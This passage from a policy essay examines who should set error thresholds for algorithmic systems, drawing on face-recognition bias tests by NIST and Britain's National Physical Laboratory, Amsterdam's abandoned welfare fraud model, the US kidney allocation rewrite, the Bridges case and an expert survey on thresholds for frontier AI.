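Some vendors care about these numbers. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that in 2022 the French company Idemia announced that its algorithm was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competing ones. Idemia would be unlikely to advertise fairness between groups if nobody had measured it. The company was still advertising its place in NIST's rankings in August 2026, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).

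Whether publication made the products fairer is less certain. The Federation followed several leading vendors through successive versions of their software. Some had greatly reduced the differences between groups, while others had not, or had even increased them. So vendors can reduce these differences, but publication alone doesn't compel them to. Nobody knows what the same companies would have done without NIST's tables. Disparities are also falling in NIST's tests of age-estimation software, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is encouraging, but age estimation is a different technology.

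NIST's tests are voluntary, so a vendor can also skip them. In 2020 the vendor Rank One pointed out that several prominent companies had submitted nothing to the one-to-one test for at least three years, and said buyers should avoid those companies (Biometric Update, *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*). This kind of enforcement by competitors works only if buyers listen.

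Published figures also leave room for favourable readings. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, by the Security Industry Association, a trade body, discusses an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and stresses that both rates are very low. That is a fair point for unlocking a phone, but suppose a shop used the same setting to compare every customer with 1,000 suspected thieves. If the comparisons were independent, a Black woman who wasn't on the list would have a 63% chance of at least one false match, compared with about 10% for a white man.

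### A British test on real streets

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, went further than NIST by testing a system as police use it and recommending a setting. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results for the Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police. Both forces used NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, to scan crowds for people on a watchlist.

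NPL recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76 through agencies for film extras and from the police cadets. In July and August 2022, the volunteers walked past police cameras during five real operations, four in central London and one in Cardiff. NPL saved the video and later replayed it through NeoFace at several match thresholds, using a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photos. This watchlist was around 20 times as large as any the police had used, which created more chances for mistakes and made any pattern in them easier to see.

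The table shows the results with the original face-detection settings. The software's default match threshold was 0.60.

| Match threshold | Recognised when on the watchlist | Asian volunteers falsely matched (of 98) | Black volunteers falsely matched (of 111) | White volunteers falsely matched (of 170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
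| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched one Black volunteer in five and one white volunteer in 57. Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance at 0.58 and 0.56 but not at 0.60 or above. But the software missed more of the people the police were looking for at stricter settings, 21% at 0.64 compared with 6% at 0.56.

Smaller watchlists produce fewer false alerts. About 35,000 people passed the cameras on one of the London days. For a crowd that size and a watchlist of 10,000 photos, Mansfield's estimates imply roughly five false alerts a day at a threshold of 0.60 and 23 at 0.56. With the 1,000 photos more typical of South Wales, even 0.56 would produce only two or three. Police using the same threshold can therefore treat people acceptably in Cardiff and badly in London.

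Mansfield recommended 0.6 or above "where operationally possible", which left the decision to the police. His report does not record which setting the two forces later used, so someone who walks past a camera can't tell from the report which row of the table applies.

NPL also had to decide what "equitable" meant, and here Rudner and Douglas look right. It counted the system as equitable if results did not differ between groups, if any difference was not statistically significant, or if the difference had virtually no practical effect on outcomes. The significance criterion is weak because a small trial rarely finds a significant difference, so a laboratory could make a system look fairer by recruiting fewer volunteers.

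Two of the results were very close. After NPL adjusted the face-detection settings, the software at 0.60 recognised Black women on the watchlist 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, was 0.051. NPL had fixed its cut-off at 0.05 in advance, so the gap did not count. (In this case the error would favour a wanted person, who is more likely to walk past unnoticed.)

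At the same setting, the software falsely matched seven volunteers, of whom four were Asian, three Black and none white. White volunteers accounted for 45% of the walks past the camera, so if every walk carried the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be white is about 1.5%. This calculation is rough, and the comparison was chosen to fit results already seen. Still, it is hard to conclude from seven people that a setting of 0.60 is fair, and 0.64, which produced no false matches, looks considerably safer.

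### The Idemia and Corsight tests

NPL has since used similar methods on other products, including the software behind the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) summarises NPL's test of the software chosen for a new national service, which will compare images from crime scenes with custody photos. NPL found settings at which the software was highly accurate and showed no significant variation between groups.

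The Home Office summary gives no figures for those settings and refers readers to NPL's full report. It says that NPL's test results will inform the settings the Home Office recommends, and that the police can later consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". Trained operators will review every suggested match.

For live cameras, NPL tested Apollo 4, from the company Corsight, at thresholds of 63, 55 and 50. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at 63 and 55. It gives no result for 50, the loosest of the three, which is where one would expect trouble after the NeoFace test. (Corsight's scores are on a different scale from NeoFace's.)

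In all three tests, NPL found settings without significant differences between groups. But Mansfield's tables also show what a looser setting would do and whom it would harm. A summary that mentioned only the good settings would be much less useful to a critic, or to a police officer considering a looser one.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute also tests frontier AI models without certifying them. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function". It describes the tests as a way to check companies' claims, help them improve their safeguards and keep the government informed.

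The institute wrote this before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. It has kept the statement on its website with a note about the new name, which suggests but doesn't prove that it still sees its role this way.

The institute's reason for not certifying models differs from NIST's. NIST leaves the threshold to the system's owner because owners have different needs, which would remain true however good the tests became. The institute doubts that current tests can show with confidence that a model is safe. It had also begun work on capability thresholds, and hoped to "define in advance which evaluation results we would consider above the threshold". It therefore planned to set thresholds, or at least to identify them, once the science allows it.

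The institute already uses a kind of threshold when it decides which results are worrying or surprising enough to justify more testing. It starts with automated tests that take a few days. If these produce such results, it moves on to one or two weeks of partly manual testing and then, if necessary, to several weeks of work by experts.

Douglas's argument also has more force here than in face recognition. NIST runs each algorithm in a fixed way and counts the errors, but a language model's score depends on how the tester words the questions, what tools the model gets and whether the tester trains it further for the task. The institute admits it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to find the most a model can do. A low score might mean the model is harmless or the testers stopped too early, and deciding when to stop is partly a decision about how bad it would be to miss something.

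Publishing results and leaving the threshold to the deployer would also change little when the deployer is the company that built the model, as OpenAI was while it used Astra internally, because the developer would still set the threshold.

### When the deployer chooses badly

Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian were conscientious people who understood the probability they received, which may not be true of those who deploy face recognition. Grother and colleagues wrote that it is "incumbent upon the system owner to know their algorithm", and advised owners to measure accuracy on their own images. They supplied more than 1,200 pages of charts to help. NIST can't make anyone read them, and a small police force or a chain of shops may have nobody able to interpret them.

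The published error rates may not cover the use in question. The Federation reports that the best system for searching mugshots missed one person in 500 on that task, but about one in 30 when it had to match pictures from a kiosk with visa photos. Error rates are usually higher still for surveillance footage. Where the police use no match threshold, as in Washington County, the result depends on the officer who looks through the candidates.

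Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit after face recognition software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood. The police arrested him without other evidence to support the match, and no threshold on NIST's error-rate curve would have made the picture good enough to rely on.

A defender of publication can rightly say that deployers are responsible for these failures, and that testers have at least given everyone else the means to hold deployers to account. Any public limit on error rates also depends on somebody having measured them. But this means the view works only if some other authority can stop a bad choice of threshold.

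Between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mostly in neighbourhoods that were disproportionately non-white. It used poor photos and trained its staff badly. Employees confronted customers because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid had chosen the system, the photos and the shops, but the errors harmed its customers. Federal regulators eventually banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

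## The view that the people affected should have a say

Supporters of the fifth view think that people like Rite Aid's customers should help decide how many errors are tolerable. They argue on moral grounds that a company or agency that gains from a system shouldn't be the only judge of how much harm other people must put up with. Their practical argument is that people who live with the errors know about harms that experts overlook. An official may count a mistaken fraud investigation as a few hours of staff time, while the applicant has to wait for her rent money and explain her bank statements to a stranger.

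This doesn't show that affected people should decide alone. Welfare applicants suffer from needless investigations but hardly at all from missed fraud, so they might sensibly prefer no checks. Taxpayers, who pay for missed fraud, also need someone to represent them.

A "say" can also mean very different amounts of power:

- **Consultation.** Officials ask for people's opinions and may ignore them.
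- **A seat.** Affected people vote on the body that decides, but others can outvote them.
- **A veto.** Nothing happens without their consent. German works councils come close to this, since an employer can't introduce technology that monitors staff unless the council agrees or an arbitration board settles the dispute.
- **The right to sue.** A citizen can't set the threshold but can make a court examine how somebody else handled it.

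Amsterdam consulted its welfare recipients about a fraud-detection model, American kidney patients won seats on a board, and a man in Cardiff sued the police.

### How Amsterdam defined a fair fraud check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out new welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people at home, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people while catching more errors. Officials had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government resigned in 2021 after the authorities, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

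The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality. It produced a risk score, and anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city then had to decide what would count as treating groups equally. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model on four possible measures.

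| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch people on the second measure and harder on foreigners on the other three. No adjustment could have made all four equal. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each. In the first group, 100 applications contain serious errors, and in the second, 200 do. A model finds half of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 50 people in each. The burden of wrongful flags is equal, at 5% of applicants, but half of the flagged people in the first group have done nothing wrong, compared with a third in the second.

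Amsterdam chose the third measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the second measure focused too much on the model's efficiency. The city's reason was humane, but an applicant with nothing to hide would probably care more about the fourth measure. Non-Dutch applicants fared 29% worse than Dutch applicants on the city's measure and 70% worse on the fourth. The gap is smaller on the city's measure because it divides by all applicants, including those who did need investigating, and the figures imply that a larger share of non-Dutch applications needed it (about 60%, against 47%).

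### What the Participation Council objected to

A Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients, other citizens and representatives of interest groups advised the city. In late 2021, staff presented Smart Check to the council and explained the data, the variables and the tests for bias. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, records three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. It also called the use of so much personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. And it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

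The 3% argument is good even by engineering standards. Under the cost rule for match thresholds, treating someone as an impostor requires stronger evidence when impostors are rarer. The council's point about democratic control was also fair, because the elected city council only learned of the project in March 2023, just before the pilot.

The developers removed age and some other variables, then carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, agreed that everyone had been against it from the start. But the members objected to the model's purpose as well as its accuracy, and the city had asked them mainly to improve it.

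The first full test, in May 2022, partly supported the critics. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city's caseworkers were also biased, but they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and did the opposite among applications that hadn't. This almost closed the gap between the two groups, but the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city hadn't checked. Van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, so she might plausibly have asked about mothers if the city had let the council choose which groups to test.

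### The pilot and the decision to stop

Before the pilot, the city published an entry called *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. In it, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and assessed applications better than staff did.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the bias by nationality had reversed, with Dutch nationals now more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners. The model also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, without finding problems much more often.

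Lighthouse suspected that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the applications in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced investigations but wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

The city's research platform gives a more favorable account, saying that the model appeared to outperform the old method, false positives fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is more convincing on performance because its reporters had results broken down by group, although the city calculated those results for them and couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier analysis. The city may be right to call the bias analysis inconclusive. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

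De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. He put the burden of proof on the model, much as OpenAI did with Astra. The elected council backed him the following April. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

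Nobody applied the same standard to the caseworkers. The city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. When the reporters asked van der Vliet about this, she said her group had always called the old process discriminatory.

The city says on its platform that citizens played a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check. They did get variables removed, but they had asked the city to stop the project 20 months before it did, and it stopped after its own pilot went badly. An agency can easily use consultation as cover in this way, listing the meetings it held and leaving out the advice it rejected.

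A city can close an advisory body it created, as Amsterdam did when it abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the official decision, cites an evaluation which found that the system wasn't working properly. There is no evidence that Smart Check was the reason. A year later the city set up a successor under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The city's executive appoints its six to twelve members and must explicitly weigh any advice that arrives on time. Members of the old council can't join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also means that nobody on the new body was on the council during the argument over Smart Check.

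### Ten years to rewrite the kidney rules

In the United States, an algorithm decides who is offered each kidney from a dead donor. More than 100,000 people are waiting, and the algorithm coordinates about 15,000 transplants a year. It has no pass threshold, but its designers face a similar choice about whose losses matter more. Patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials spent a decade rewriting it, finishing in 2014. The scholar David Robinson describes the process in *Voices in the Code*, published by the Russell Sage Foundation, and in a shorter recorded talk, Data & Society's *Databite No. 140*.

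The old rules for allocating donor kidneys wasted some of them, because an elderly patient might receive a young donor's kidney that would outlive him, while a young patient might receive an old donor's kidney and later need another transplant. The first proposal for changing the rules was to give each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it.

In February 2007 hundreds of people discussed this plan at an airport hotel in Dallas. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, was the first speaker who was neither a medical doctor nor a PhD. He and his daughters had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He argued that the rule would punish him for looking after himself, because he had made his own kidneys last and would be older when he needed a new one. A tally of life years doesn't show this drawback, since it counts a patient who stayed healthy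 until 60 the same as any other 60-year-old.

A separate organisation that analyses transplant data had simulated the plan and found that it would triple the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties and roughly halve the share going to people over 50. The planners dropped it. Robinson says in the talk that they did so after the Dallas meeting, but Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) dates a version of the proposal to 2008, so Grawe's speech probably helped but didn't decide the outcome by itself.

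The next plan gave the best 20% of kidneys to the patients expected to live longest and matched the rest by age, with donor and recipient no more than 15 years apart. The federal government objected that this broke the law against age discrimination. The final rule, which took effect in December 2014, dropped age-matching and allocated the other 80% mostly by waiting time.

The planners also began counting waiting time from when a patient first needs dialysis, rather than from when the patient joined the list, which had favoured people with good doctors. The gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant then narrowed greatly.

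Patients had more power here than in Amsterdam. Under the current bylaws, transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the algorithm. The other members can still outvote them, and patients don't vote as a bloc because their interests differ. A 25-year-old on dialysis, for example, would have gained from the plan that Grawe opposed. Having patients on the board at least allows them to argue about such differences openly.

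The process took ten years, during which the wasteful rules stayed in force. Legal and technical problems caused some of the delay, and nobody knows how much faster the surgeons would have been if they had decided alone. Still, a process this slow could hardly keep pace with frontier AI, where developers replace their best models within months.

Robinson also found hardly any discussion of geographic zones in thousands of pages of records from the ten years of debate. The country was divided into zones, and a kidney went first to patients in the donor's zone. Of the factors that weren't supposed to affect a patient's chances, the zone mattered most, ahead of education and ethnicity. Robinson thinks nobody had the political will to reopen the question of zones, and that the details of the algorithm drew attention away from it.

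In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because lungs from nearby New Jersey could go to less urgent patients there. Within days the transplant network replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital, and it did the same for kidneys in 2021. Her lawsuit started a change that a decade of meetings had failed to bring about. But it also changed the odds of getting a transplant for patients across the country who weren't in court and couldn't comment.

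Lay people have prejudices too. In the early 1960s a hospital in Seattle had far more patients than its few dialysis machines could treat, so it asked a committee of ordinary citizens to choose among those who were medically suitable. The members seem to have preferred men with jobs and families. Patients now have a vote on how the transplant list works, but hospitals leave the decision about who may join it to committees of professionals, and patients are often excluded. OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant Selection Committees* (2025) reports that three researchers want patients to take part.

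### Bridges and the duty to find out

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near police face recognition cameras in Cardiff twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He wasn't on a watchlist, and the software would have deleted his image almost at once. He sued South Wales Police with support from the campaign group Liberty. By then the force had used the system about 50 times and had scanned perhaps 500,000 faces.

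Bridges lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The most relevant ground here concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their policies might discriminate. Bridges complained that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, though he didn't claim that it was.

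Bridges could hardly have proved that the facial recognition software was biased. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for him, couldn't assess it without knowing which faces the developer had trained it on. The vendor's witness said details of the training data were commercially sensitive. The judges thought the secrecy might be understandable but that it didn't excuse the police, who couldn't delegate their duty to a supplier. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying question as whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing, and in *Bridges* the government had to bear it.

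One of the police's two main defences was that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that the force could not tell from these checks whether its software was biased.

The police also relied on a review of 290 alerts by one of their constables, who found that 208 were false and concluded that he had seen no bias. The alerts were false for 82% of the women flagged and 66% of the men. He attributed the higher rate for women partly to two women on the watchlist with unusually generic faces. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones.

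But he had calculated the share of alerts that were wrong, when he needed the share of innocent passers-by who set off an alert. As in Amsterdam, the two measures can give opposite results. Only about three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who weren't white, but that number is meaningless without a count of how many such people walked past. To protect privacy, the police had deleted the faces of everyone who didn't match, so they couldn't make that count, and bias was harder to detect.

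The Court of Appeal held that the force had "not done all that they reasonably could". It found no clear evidence that the software was biased and set no limit on its error rates. It also rejected Bridges's claim that the surveillance was disproportionate, reasoning that the possible benefits were great and the effect on him was small. His only remedy was a declaration that the police had broken the law.

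A right to sue is therefore a weak way to choose a threshold, but it can be a good way to force someone to test the system. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory ran its street trial of the same vendor's software for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police. The judgment may not have been the only reason for the trial, but the trial addressed the question the judges had said the force must ask. The police still choose the match setting. The equality duty binds public bodies, so a British shop that used face recognition as Rite Aid did could not be sued for breaching it.

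### What 166 experts thought

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts who should set thresholds for advanced AI. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD's AI policy group and Oxford University. In autumn 2024, the experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The experts disagreed more with AI companies setting thresholds alone than with any other statement in the survey (an average of −1.43). They also disagreed with companies setting them now and governments later (−1.03) and, less strongly, with governments setting them alone (−0.42). They generally wanted several kinds of stakeholder to set thresholds together. One of the statements they agreed with most was that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54).

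Experts were apparently less keen on hearing from ordinary people. Schuett and colleagues chart six groups that might give input, in what looks like order of support, with academics first and the general public last. Affected people rank above AI companies but below civil society and intergovernmental bodies. Of nine ways to justify a threshold, basing it on people's preferences also seems to have had the least support. But how much danger to accept isn't a purely technical question, even if experts are right that the public knows little about AI models.

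The sample has limits. The researchers invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part, and only about 125 answered the questions on who should set thresholds and who should give input. Most invitations went to the OECD's own network of experts. About 71% of those who gave their gender were men, and almost half of those who gave their country lived in the United States or Britain. Answers also differed by sector. On whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, private-sector participants averaged 0.5 and the others 1.33.

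A public consultation ran alongside the survey. Anyone who found it on the OECD's website and logged in could answer, and 45 people did. Twelve of them stressed the need for expert assessment, and eight stressed the need for public consultation. The respondents were too few and too self-selected to show what the public wants.

### How much risk would the public accept?

Researchers have studied this question for other technologies since the 1960s. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the answer from the number of deaths people already tolerated from different activities. He estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when somebody else imposes them. On that reasoning, a threshold for a model that could harm bystanders should be far stricter than one for a model that could harm only its users.

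Starr's method assumes that people are content with the risks they live with. In a small 1978 study in Oregon, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies. The participants considered the existing risks of most of them too high.

Polls about AI are common, but few produce numbers that could be used to set a threshold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of those surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. This suggests a low tolerance for risk, but it doesn't give a tester a threshold. No test can prove a model safe, and people who insist on proof in a poll might accept some risk in return for a cancer drug.

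A better study would also tell people about the benefits and ask them to choose between specific options. For example, it could ask whether they would accept a one-year delay in new medicines to cut the annual chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The answers would still depend heavily on wording, since few people have a feel for the difference between those two numbers. A group that met for several weekends and questioned experts would probably give steadier answers, but it would include far fewer people.

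### Secret tests and a risk to everyone

Unlike Amsterdam's welfare recipients, a lay panel on frontier AI would have trouble seeing all the evidence. Developers can't publish everything about a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, because the questions and answers might be dangerous. Without that evidence, the panel may approve whatever the company proposes.

But its members wouldn't need to see the test questions to decide how much risk was acceptable. They could set a limit on harm, such as a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people, and leave specialists to work out what test score corresponds to it. The specialists could get that conversion wrong or deliberately skew it, so someone independent would have to check their work. *Bridges* offers a model for such a check, since the public never learned what was in the vendor's training data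 but the police still had to satisfy themselves that the software was fair. American grand juries also show that ordinary people can hear evidence in secret.

The harder problem is deciding who should be on the panel. Finnish law gives a municipality a veto over a nuclear plant on its land, which works because a plant has a fixed location. A pandemic started with an AI model's help could reach anyone, including people in countries where the developer sells nothing. If everyone is affected, the panel can't seat every group, and giving each group a veto would block every model.

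The usual answer is that elected governments represent everyone, which would make this view an argument for letting governments set the thresholds. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because voters in one country can't speak for the rest of the world, and a single election decides hundreds of questions at once. A randomly selected panel could represent a population more directly, without the financial interests of an industry committee. However, its members would still have to come from a particular population, and whoever chose the experts who briefed them would have considerable influence over the result.

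Some people also have more at stake than others. Laboratory workers, hospital staff and operators of water systems would be among the first to deal with a biological or cyber attack, and they know how their defences fail in practice. A panel could reserve seats for them, as the transplant board does for patients. They could tell a developer how much an extra hour of warning would help, though they wouldn't represent everyone.

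## Do thresholds hold when they become costly?

A threshold is easy to keep while every product passes it comfortably. The five views differ most over what happens when somebody badly wants to sell or use a product that fails. Those who trust developers expect them to keep their word to protect their reputations, while critics expect developers to find a respectable reason to change the threshold.

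Changing a threshold isn't always wrong, since the first version is usually a guess. FIDO's committee both tightened and loosened its limits within two years, and some of those changes were probably sensible. The difficulty is telling a correction from capture, and four questions help:

1. Did the people in charge announce the change beforehand?
2. Did they have new evidence that the old threshold was wrong?
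3. Could outsiders challenge the change before it took effect?
4. Would they have made the change if the result had gone the other way?

The fourth question matters most and is the hardest to answer. Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in its test just after a product it favours narrowly fails. The laboratory is correcting a mistake if it would have looked equally hard for flaws after a narrow pass. Nobody can observe what it would have done, but outsiders can check whether it has ever acted on similar evidence when doing so was against its own interests.

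### British police raise a threshold and lower it again

The Police National Database lets British police search about 19 million custody photos. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera or a phone, and the software lists similar faces that score above the match threshold. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month. A false match puts at risk someone who may have been arrested once, years ago, and have no connection with the crime.

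In late 2023 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software for bias. The laboratory shared its first findings, which pointed to a possible bias, in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister (Jones, 2026).

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased. Their national council ordered forces to use a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the next month. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on council documents they saw.

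Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published an updated version on 4 December 2025. The next day the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The public learned of the reversal from the journalists a few days later.

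### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports searches for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photos, using pictures from the laboratory's earlier street trial. In 3,513 searches, the collection included the volunteer's own photo, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, it didn't, so any result was false.

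| Match threshold | Right person found | False result, all volunteers | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

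On these photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 seems worthwhile, because it removes more than 90% of the false results and loses only 1.6 percentage points of the correct ones.

The table also shows why a ratio between groups can mislead. At 0.70, searches for Black volunteers produced false results about four times as often as searches for white volunteers, and at 0.80 about 140 times as often. Yet Black volunteers were far better off at 0.80, where their rate was 5.5% instead of 51%. (The larger ratio is also very uncertain, because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as itself.)

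The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) does report that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting used by police". Only thresholds of 0.80 or lower reached that rate, so the police were probably using one at which at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the collection returned somebody else. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's, which gives the software more chances to make a false match at any given threshold.

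### Why 14% doesn't show how many leads the police lost

The share of searches that return a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that means about 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. Both percentages include wrong matches as well as right ones, so the fall may hurt detectives less than it seems.

Two imaginary months fit the figures equally well. In both, police run 1,000 searches, and each result is either right or wrong.

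| | Lower threshold: right | Lower threshold: wrong | Higher threshold: right | Higher threshold: wrong | Useful leads lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suspects are in the database | 140 | 420 | 138 | 2 | 2 |
| Many are, but the pictures are poor | 480 | 80 | 139 | 1 | 341 |

In the first case the police have less work and lose almost no real leads, but in the second they lose most of them. The laboratory's results look more like the first case, but its photos were mostly sharp and well lit. Security camera pictures tend to produce lower scores even when the software has found the right person, so a higher threshold could exclude many correct matches. The laboratory warned that the threshold might need adjusting for image quality.

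The police had records of earlier searches that led to a confirmed identification, and could have rerun a sample of them at the higher threshold to count how many correct matches were lost. The reported complaints concern the total number of leads, not how many were correct.

### The official defence and what happened next

The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions itself. A trained operator checks every possible match, an investigating officer then reviews it, and the police must find other evidence before they act. A wrong match harms nobody if both people reject it. The ministry also stresses that the software rarely misses the right person, which matters a great deal to the victim of a rape or a stabbing.

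The laboratory didn't test the human checks, so the defence depends on how well officers carry them out. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design" (quoted in Quinn, *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*). Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights. Liberty (2025), the campaign group that backed Edward Bridges's lawsuit, called the continued use of the system "deeply troubling".

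The government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectorate found that officers had sometimes relied on possible matches without enough checks and had not always recorded their searches. These findings weaken the official defence. The missing records also make the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring, because errors are hard to trace without them.

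The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Before the brief change, the rate for forces' searches was 56%, though the two figures may not cover the same system. Better pictures or a larger database could explain some of the rise, but the figures are not evidence of a stricter threshold.

The Home Office has bought a replacement, the Idemia algorithm that did well in the laboratory's tests, but the police will still need to choose a fair setting and keep to it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the tested version of the old software dates from 2020 and that its maker has updated it several times since. The police therefore faced a harder trade-off between reducing bias and getting leads than they would have with newer software.

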